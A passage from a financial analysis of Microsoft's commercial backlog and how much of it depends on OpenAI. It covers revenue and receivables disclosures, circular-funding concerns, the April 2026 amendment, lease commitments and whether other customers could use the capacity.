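Hood told Thill that Microsoft had published OpenAI's share of the backlog to draw attention to the other 55%. She put that part at roughly $350 billion and called it "larger than most peers, more diversified than most peers". She said much less about OpenAI itself, stating that Microsoft was still its "provider of scale" and felt "quite good" about the partnership.

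Hood's answer fairly addresses the fear that Microsoft's cloud business would have little left without OpenAI. But Thill had asked how durable OpenAI's commitment was, and Hood gave no evidence that OpenAI could pay.

The other 55% of the backlog is also less diversified than it sounds. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If Microsoft counted all of it, Anthropic accounted for about 11 of the 28 percentage points of growth that Hood cited, and growth without Anthropic was about 17%. OpenAI and Anthropic would then make up $311 billion, almost half of the backlog. Although the two companies compete, both need customers to keep spending more on AI models.

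### Whether Microsoft is funding its own customer

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is too small to explain much of the backlog, despite the related criticism that the business is circular because OpenAI spends Microsoft's money on Azure. By December 2025, Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion, about 4% of the $281 billion OpenAI backlog, and had promised only $1.3 billion more.

Microsoft paid OpenAI about $0.2 billion as an investor between December 2025 and June 2026. In the fiscal year that ended in June, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026). That is twice the total it had ever paid in as an investor. OpenAI therefore has to pay nearly all of its Microsoft bill from its own sales and from other investors and lenders.

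The charge is stronger for the early years of the partnership, when OpenAI had little revenue and probably spent much of Microsoft's money on Azure. Microsoft still pays OpenAI under their revenue-sharing arrangements, but it does not publish the amount, so readers cannot work out the net flow of money between the two companies.

Outside investment in OpenAI can also improve Microsoft's results twice, first through another dilution gain and then through revenue if OpenAI spends the money on Azure. Both entries follow accounting rules, but both depend on investors' willingness to keep funding OpenAI.

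### What OpenAI can pay with

AskFuzz's *OpenAI July revenue beats entire Q2 performance* summarizes several figures on OpenAI's finances that CNBC reported. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion, up from about $500 billion at the recapitalization. In February 2026 the company told investors that it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion in total on computing by 2030. CNBC also reported on an internal message meant to reassure employees about the business, but such a message cannot replace financial accounts.

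If OpenAI bought all of Microsoft's $281 billion by 2030, it would spend 47% of that $600 billion with Microsoft and have about $319 billion left for every other supplier. OpenAI was also discussing up to $250 billion of funding support from the chipmaker Nvidia to help it lease a large data center in Ohio. The charge of circular funding fits that arrangement better than Microsoft's, since the support would be nearly as large as the whole Azure commitment. The support would not help OpenAI pay Microsoft, and OpenAI would also have to pay for the lease from the same sales.

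OpenAI's high valuation helps it pay Microsoft. It could raise about $43 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of its $852 billion valuation. That would cover slightly more than a year of payments to Microsoft at the latest rate of $10 billion a quarter. OpenAI can repeat this only while investors accept the valuation.

AskFuzz reports that OpenAI has confidentially filed for a stock market listing, which may lead to much better evidence. Under US rules, a company that files confidentially must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting its shares to investors. The public filing would include OpenAI's audited revenue and cash flow, and probably its purchase commitments to all its suppliers.

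### Revenue and receivables in Microsoft's later filings

Microsoft reported in its January 10-Q that no customer had provided more than 10% of its revenue, so OpenAI provided at most $8.1 billion in the December quarter. The annual report gave the first actual figure for revenue from OpenAI, $24.1 billion, and also showed that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June 2026. Both amounts are in Note 1 of the accounts, which Deloitte audited.

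*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) cites a $10 billion figure from Microsoft's filing for the September 2026 quarter. OpenAI brought in more that quarter than either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft's total revenue was $92.3 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

| Period | Revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's total revenue | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
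| December 2025 quarter | at most $8.1 billion | $81.3 billion | at most 10% |
| Fiscal year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | $331.8 billion | 7.3% |
| September 2026 quarter | about $10 billion | $92.3 billion | about 11% |

In its annual report, Microsoft attributes the new disclosure to ASC 850, the US accounting rule on related parties. The rule requires a company to disclose material dealings with businesses it is closely tied to, including any investee it accounts for under the equity method. Microsoft was already using that method for OpenAI before the recapitalization, so the rule does not fully explain the timing. The most likely reason is that the sums had become too large to leave out, though Microsoft does not say so. If OpenAI stays at 11% of revenue, Microsoft will also fall under a separate rule that requires companies to disclose in their annual accounts any customer that provides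 10% or more of revenue.

OpenAI's payments grew fast, from an average of $6.0 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 to $10 billion in the next quarter. If they rose by the same amount each quarter, they were $3.6 billion in the September 2025 quarter, then $5.2 billion, $6.8 billion, $8.4 billion and $10 billion. Microsoft has not published this quarterly breakdown, but it fits the yearly total and stays below the December ceiling.

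On that path, the $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed in June equals about 65 days of sales. Microsoft's usual payment terms are 30 to 60 days, and a supplier that invoices after delivery will always have some sales it has not yet billed. OpenAI also accounted for 7.4% of Microsoft's current receivables, almost the same as its share of revenue. So there was no sign that OpenAI was paying unusually late, although a single balance cannot rule it out.

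OpenAI accounts for a far larger share of Microsoft's AI business than of its total revenue. A rough calculation supports the estimate in Corden's (2026) headline, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) put the annual run rate of its AI business, which is its current pace of sales extended over a full year, at $37 billion, up 123%. If growth is steady, that implies AI revenue of about $34 billion for fiscal 2026, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is about 70% of that. The calculation assumes that Microsoft counts everything it receives from OpenAI as AI revenue.

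### How long $281 billion would take

At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take about seven years to spend the $281 billion it has committed, but different assumptions would give very different estimates.

| Assumption | Time needed for $281 billion |
|---|---|
| Purchases stay at $10 billion a quarter | 7 years |
| $2 billion of the $10 billion is shared revenue, and purchases stay at $8 billion | almost 9 years |
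| Purchases start at $10 billion and rise by $1.6 billion each quarter | about 3½ years |

The second row accounts for OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, which are part of the $10 billion but are not purchases of Azure services. Microsoft does not publish the size of these payments, so the $2 billion is invented. The third row assumes that growth continues at the rate estimated for the past year. The $281 billion is the balance at December 2025, and OpenAI had used some of it by September 2026.

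Seven years is plausible, because equal purchases over that period would have an average duration of three and a half years, within the 3.1 to 3.7 years that Microsoft's published average suggested for OpenAI. To finish by the end of 2030, the date of its computing target, OpenAI's purchases would have to average about $14 billion a quarter from January 2026. OpenAI had not reached that rate by September, but it would in about three more quarters on the path estimated above.

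### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. The amendment allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon and its cloud business, AWS, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. The API was the main product still tied to Azure, so the amendment presumably loosened that tie.

Losing exclusivity does not in itself reduce what OpenAI has promised to buy. CentrumXP still lists the $250 billion commitment, as does 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (October 2026), but neither article is proof that the commitment is unchanged. CentrumXP may be repeating the October 2025 terms, because it also gives Microsoft's stake as 27%, while the annual report it describes puts the stake at about 25%.

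The backlog is better evidence of whether the companies cut OpenAI's commitment. It rose by $51 billion in the June quarter, the first to end after the amendment. If the companies had cut the commitment by $100 billion, the backlog from other customers would have had to grow by about $150 billion in three months, and its yearly growth rate would have jumped. Instead, that rate slipped from 26% to 25%. A large cut is therefore very unlikely, though a small one could be hard to see in these figures.

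The amendment probably matters more for what OpenAI buys beyond its commitment. OpenAI can now buy more of those additional services from Amazon, and it will have more bargaining power when the Azure contract comes up for renewal.

### What Microsoft has committed in return

Microsoft has to build or rent the data centers before it can deliver the services. About two-thirds of the $37.5 billion it spent in the December quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and ordinary processors. It had also signed $155.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, most of them for data centers. Microsoft reported that this figure had more than doubled to $329.1 billion by June 2026 and that some of the leases were conditional. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins, so readers have to look for this amount in the note on leases.

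Comparing OpenAI's $281 billion of commitments directly with Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases would be misleading. The leases cover all of Microsoft's customers and its own products, and Microsoft does not disclose how much it is spending for OpenAI.

On the January call, Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein pointed out that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while its backlog had an average duration of only two and a half. Hood replied that short software contracts lower the average, and that customers had already contracted for most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying. She said the contracts with some of the largest customers cover the chips' entire useful life.

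Hood's answer addresses the risk that a contract ends while the chips still have years of use left, but not the risk that a customer stops paying halfway through. It also applies more to chips than to buildings. Microsoft's finance leases, which it uses mainly for large data center sites, had an average of 13 years left, probably well beyond the end of OpenAI's contract.

If OpenAI paid late, the $6.0 billion receivable would grow. Microsoft could easily absorb the loss of the full amount, which is about 4% of its yearly operating income of $155.2 billion. A renegotiation could do far more damage, though it might not cause an immediate loss because the backlog is not an asset on the balance sheet. Microsoft would report a smaller backlog and then lower revenue, while rent and depreciation (the yearly charge for wear on its equipment) continued. At the September pace, Microsoft receives $40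 billion a year in revenue from OpenAI. In the extreme case where it lost all of that revenue and could neither resell the capacity nor save any costs, its operating income would fall by about a quarter.

Microsoft can also slow its spending, though that is much harder with leases it has already signed. Bishop reported that it spent $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion, but a gap like that may come from late deliveries.

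### Whether other customers could use the capacity

Microsoft's main defense is that its data centers are "fungible", meaning it can switch them between customers and its own products. Nadella made this case in October 2025 and said Microsoft had turned some business away, according to CRN Asia. In January, Hood said that demand still exceeded supply and that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs that came online between July and December. Some went instead to Microsoft's researchers and its Copilot assistants. Microsoft could presumably redirect capacity that OpenAI did not want to those uses or to waiting Azure customers.

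Much of Azure's 48% growth in the September 2026 quarter probably came from OpenAI, so it is limited evidence of demand from other customers. Azure's revenue rose by about $10.8 billion from a year earlier, to $33.2 billion. By the estimate above, OpenAI's payments rose by $6.4 billion over the same period, though some of that is shared revenue, which may not count as Azure sales. The June quarter's backlog growth is stronger evidence of demand from other customers, because none of it came from the leading AI developers.

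The strength of the defense depends on why OpenAI would fall short. If it lost users to Anthropic or Google, as Wettemann feared, the computing work would move to those rivals. Anthropic already buys from Azure and might well take over the capacity, but Google has its own data centers. If businesses and consumers spent less on AI than expected, other customers would cut back along with OpenAI, and Microsoft might have to rent out its GPUs at much lower prices.
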